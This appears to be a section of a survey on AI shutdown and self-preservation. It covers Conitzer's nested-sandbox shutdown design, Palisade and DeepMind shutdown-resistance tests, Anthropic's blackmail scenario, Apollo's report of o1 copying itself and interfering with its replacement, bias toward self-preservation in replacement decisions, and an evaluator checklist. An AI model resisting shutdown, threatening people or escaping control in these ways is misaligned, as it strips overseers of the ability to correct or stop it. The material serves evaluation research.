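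Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI escape. For example, the designers could tell the AI about a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or could persuade a person to visit the site, would use that ability to shut itself down. If the designers worried about manipulation, they could also open the inner sandbox to an AI that solved puzzles about what people believe and want.

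#### What it does to a survival term

A survival term works against this goal. Suppose there are no floods, shutting down earns the sampling robot a one-off reward of 100, and γ is 0.975. Postponing shutdown by a day reduces the value of that reward by 2.5 through discounting. A day on the ridge is worth only 2, so the robot shuts down at once. With a survival term of 1 a day, the day is worth 3, so the robot postpones shutdown that day and every day after. If shutdown has strict priority, as in the lexicographic utility, the survival term can't outweigh it.

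Strict priority also worsens another problem, which is that the AI might spend all its time looking for a way out. Conitzer raises this worry but expects that designers can make the AI give up after a short while and turn to its task. That works if shutdown has a finite value. Suppose escaping is worth 100 more to the robot than carrying on, its chance of escaping is 5 per cent on the first day, and that chance halves each day. Trying is worth 5 on the first day, 2.5 on the second and 1.25 on the third, so from the third day the robot prefers to collect two samples. If shutdown had strict priority, even a one-in-a-million chance would justify another day's search, and the robot would never get to work. A designer therefore has to choose between giving shutdown a finite value, which a survival term can outweigh, and giving it strict priority, which could leave the task undone.

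#### Dangers on the way to the switch

An AI whose goal is to be shut down may do harm in pursuing it. Conitzer's examples include an AI that destroys the world to make sure it stops running, and one that first creates other AIs to check that its shutdown has worked. An AI might also delay shutdown while it rearranges the world to suit its plan. He would add to the goal that shutdown should be quick and disturb little else, but this brings back the difficulty of specifying exactly what an AI should avoid. He also suggests making the goal to press the shutdown button and thereby shut down. If the goal were only to press the button, an AI still running afterwards might gather resources to press it again or make sure it had been pressed.

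The AI may also end up with a different goal from the one its designers specified. Conitzer mentions that it might come to value self-preservation for its own sake. Earlier training to complete every objective, a more ordinary cause, could also make it finish its task before shutting down, whatever it had to do to the world. Another danger is that the arrangement seems to work for years and users come to depend on the AI, which then finds its way out and stops. To avoid this, Conitzer would use puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

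Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would need to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which the AI can already escape the inner sandbox. People must test an AI whose ability falls between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger AIs. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off can make the product work again by strengthening the inner sandbox.

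## Testing whether a trained system acts to preserve itself

The training objectives for a large language model don't include a reward for staying in operation. A company first trains the model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. But we can't rule out self-preservation from the objectives alone, because training may produce a policy that pursues something other than the reward, and because continued operation can help with almost any task a user sets.

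Researchers have suggested two ways the tendency could arise, both still conjectures. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, argue that a model absorbs reasoning about survival as it learns to predict human writing, which is full of it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that the later training on maths and coding is responsible. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* recounts, a model rewarded mainly for correct final answers may learn to work around obstacles, including instructions.

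Asking a model about shutdown doesn't settle whether it acts to preserve itself. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that those with more training on human feedback stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that such training can also teach a model to deny the preference.

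### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model is halfway through repairing a program when an operator tells it to stop, and it keeps working. It may value its own continued operation, or it may only be trying to finish the repair. It may have misunderstood which of the two instructions takes priority. It may also be playing a role, since its training text includes many stories about machines that resist shutdown.

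| Explanation | Change that should reduce the resistance |
|---|---|
| It values continuing | Make the shutdown short and reversible, with the same task |
| It wants to finish the task | Ask it to stop after the task is done |
| It misunderstood | State which instruction has priority and who sent it |
| It is playing a part | Replace the dramatic story with ordinary work |

In the resistance inequality, the bonus b represents the first explanation and the unfinished work W represents the second. A model that has misunderstood may treat D, the penalty for carrying on, as zero. More than one explanation can be true at once, so an evaluator has to change one condition at a time.

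Testing whether a trained system acts to preserve itself can be difficult. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a report on several investigations of model behaviour, calls changing the prompt or environment by far the best way to check a suspected motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has affected. In one investigation, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived someone, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up for it.

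### A simulated world with food and poison

Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for resources. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, food provides 50, and an agent with no energy left dies. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these rules and gave no goal.

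In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a variation, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned it that the route passed through poison that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked after the "game" sentence | Obeyed despite the poison |
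|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

With a safe path to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have something like a survival instinct, which can override explicit instructions. The last column only partly supports this conclusion, because three of the larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, walked into the poison every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed its neighbour for energy in half of the other trials, so whatever led it to attack did not outweigh a direct instruction.

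The refusals are also ambiguous. The three models that obeyed got about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. An agent that dies can't collect treasure, so an agent whose only objective was the task also had a reason to refuse.

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one after the "game" sentence could be luck. If six attacks were spread at random across twelve trials, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time.

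### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade's experiments created a more direct conflict between finishing a task and being shut down. In the version Thorstad describes, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

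Telling the models to allow the shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade added that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. According to Thorstad, that fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

Other accounts give different figures. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Grok 4 resisted about 90 per cent of the time under the strengthened instruction, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates of up to 97 per cent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and position, so these accounts may describe different conditions. Until someone reconciles them, it is safer to conclude that clear instructions greatly reduced resistance in most models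 than to rely on a figure for Grok 4.

#### Separating the explanations

Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and changed the conditions one after another. They counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's, and ran each condition 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | Rate of compliance |
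|---|---:|
| Shutdown message during the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the two conditions with explicit priority, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs. The researchers conclude that the models were trying to finish what they took to be their main task, and that the risk here is an accident caused by unclear instructions. Some models may also have treated the shutdown message as a puzzle. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, its reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the challenge.

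This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but a weaker one could have escaped notice. Google DeepMind added the threat of replacement only after making the instruction so clear that models complied in 100 per cent of runs. The threat might have had a visible effect in the second condition, where 16 per cent of runs went wrong even without it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

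A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the models may have recognized that shutdown would defeat their task but given more weight to a clear instruction. If so, the models already had the reasoning behind instrumental self-preservation, and longer training on difficult tasks could strengthen it. One of the researchers replied that wanting to avoid an interruption to one task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gives little evidence of the general tendency. The two largely agree about what the models did but disagree about whether reasoning now limited to one task will extend to others as models improve.

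### Threats against an executive

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave each of 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to email at a fictional firm. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

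Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it suspected a test, which counts against the idea that it was only playing along. But being shut down would have ended both the model's operation and its work, so the scenario can't show which the model was protecting. Anthropic had also deliberately removed less harmful options from the scenario, and it said that it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use.

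In a follow-up in May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original scenario. Anthropic has since found other worrying behaviour in tests of agents, such as helping a user commit fraud, so a model that does well on this scenario may still behave badly in others.

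Researchers often find such behaviour by searching for it, which makes it hard to say how common it is in ordinary use. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges this criticism and adds that even alarming behaviour often has a harmless explanation. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and signs that a new system would soon replace it. In about 2 per cent of runs, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system. Apollo described this as a test of what o1 could do, not of what it was inclined to do.

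### Tests from 2026

#### Reversing the roles

Migliarini and colleagues tried to test self-preservation without a task or a dramatic story. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the older one with the newer one, which scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model answered once as the older system and once as the newer system. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the older system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

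The rate exceeded 40 per cent for 13 of 23 models. It was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often cited switching costs when they were the older system but dismissed those costs when they were the newer one. The rate fell as the newer system's advantage grew.

A model that argues for whichever side it is on gets a high rate even if it doesn't value its survival at all. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same pairs as outsiders. The outside judgments generally matched those of the newer system, which suggests that the threat of replacement caused most of the distortion. But when the gap was small, gpt-oss-20b's outside judgments mostly matched those of the older system, so in those cases the newer system was the one exaggerating.

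A model can get a low rate by consistently deferring as well as by weighing the evidence carefully, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment. In a separate comparison using real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores.

#### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took a recording of an agent's work, cut it off at some point, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three sources: software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' conversations with a coding assistant. They ran 63,000 tests, combining each task with seven models, six reasons for the shutdown and ten points of interruption. The model could check whether the request came from its operator by verifying a digital signature.

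Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the software repairs, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of the developer conversations. The next table covers the command-line tasks. Its second column comes from a smaller experiment without signatures. The third comes from an experiment in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result, so models were wrong to stop.

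| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests but stopped for only one false request. An evaluator who saw only the second column might call this resistance to shutdown, though it looks more like distrust of unsigned messages. With the signature system, the models also learned who their operator was and which responses they could give, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature.

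Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. The most common stated reason there, at 26 per cent, was that the task came first. In another 19 per cent of the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which is closer to a slip than to resistance. None of the named categories was a desire to keep running. That is weak evidence that the models had no such desire, because many gave no reason and a stated reason may not be the real one.

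The developer conversations were also harder to recognise as tests than the two benchmarks were. On average, two other language models gave the developer conversations a 0.79 probability of being an evaluation, compared with 0.81 for recordings of real use and about 0.95 or higher for both benchmarks. A model under test may give different estimates.

These results are less dramatic than those of the 2025 experiments. Recent models usually stop when the request is clear and they can check who sent it, and many of the exceptions seem to involve the task or the sender. But *ShutdownMod* tests only how a model responds after a request arrives. A model could get a perfect score by persuading its operator never to send one, and a robot could do so by moving out of radio range.

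### Looking for a terminal goal in recorded behaviour

Altman tries to avoid these difficulties with the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, which looks for a statistical trace of terminal self-preservation. It trains a second, much smaller model on recordings of the agent's behaviour and examines that model's state rather than the agent's own internals.

The second model is a quantum Boltzmann machine, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. It has eight hidden units, each a kind of switch that can be partly on and partly off. For a set of features v taken from a recording, their joint state ρ is

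$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j,\qquad \rho(v)=\frac{e^{-\beta H(v)}}{Z(v)}$$

Here h_j is the setting of switch j, a_j(v) is how hard the recording pushes it, and σ^x_j flips it. The constants Γ and β control how firmly the switches settle, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The protocol then takes half of the switches, A, and calculates their entropy:

$$S=-\mathrm{Tr}\big(\rho_A\log\rho_A\big)$$

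Altman hypothesizes that terminal self-preservation links the two halves of the hidden units more tightly than instrumental self-preservation does, and so produces a higher S. The full protocol adds other measures, such as whether the pattern persists over time, and filters out agents that merely move in cycles.

Altman tested the protocol on programmed agents in a 10 by 10 grid with a goal and a shutdown trap. Some agents maximised their time alive and others maximised reward. With 30 recordings of each kind, average entropy was 0.381 higher for the agents that maximised time alive, and the protocol classified every group correctly. In another experiment, Altman mixed the two objectives in eleven proportions. Average entropy rose with the weight on survival, from 0.60 to 0.84, with a correlation of 0.93. But this rise was smaller than the typical spread among recordings at any single proportion,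 so the entropy of one recording would reveal little about the agent.

S also can't measure how tightly the two halves are tied together. The formula for H has no term that links one hidden unit to another, so the units are independent for any given v. S is the sum of the four units' entropies, and it is high when the recording does little to push them on or off. With Altman's settings, its maximum is about 2.33. S might distinguish two kinds of agent in one small grid without revealing much about what they value.

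Altman reports other failures. The difference in entropy fell from 0.863 to 0.0025 as the grid grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, and it was slightly negative in a one-dimensional corridor. The protocol wrongly flagged between 40 and 75 per cent of agents designed to imitate terminal self-preservation, and 40 per cent of agents that behaved very erratically.

The protocol is far from usable on a frontier model. Each step of a recording is just seven numbers, and the exact calculation is practical for at most ten hidden units. Altman's only experiment with a language model used DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters. He fed it the grid recordings as text and found no difference in its internal activity between the two kinds of agent. He wasn't testing whether DistilGPT2 itself had a survival goal, and he describes the protocol as a first step that isn't ready for deployment.

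His use of agents with known objectives is still worth copying. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. The researchers put the models through 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a separate model scored each conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. An evaluator could use such models to check whether a new test detects the motive.

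### A checklist for evaluators

1. Vary the stakes for the system while the task stays fixed. Compare a one-hour pause with permanent deletion, and in both cases tell the model that another system will finish the work equally well. Choose a setting where compliance is neither 0 nor 100 per cent, so that a small effect can show.

2. Vary the clarity of the shutdown instruction. Start with a bare request, then say that it takes priority over the task, then give the model a way to check who sent it. If resistance disappears along the way, the model probably misunderstood the request or doubted its source.

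3. Send the request before, during and after the task. Resistance that ends when the work does is probably about the work.

4. Repeat the test in ordinary recorded work and without any story about survival. Include a model trained to value its continuation, and report the number of runs. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

5. Measure the price the system will pay to continue. Once the task is finished, W is 0, so the evaluator can offer the model a permitted trade in which it gives up points to raise its chance of staying on. If it pays 3 points but not 4 for an extra 50 percentage points, it is acting as though continued operation were worth between 6 and 8 points. Repeat the offer with larger stakes and with points that affect something real, because a model may spend imaginary points freely.
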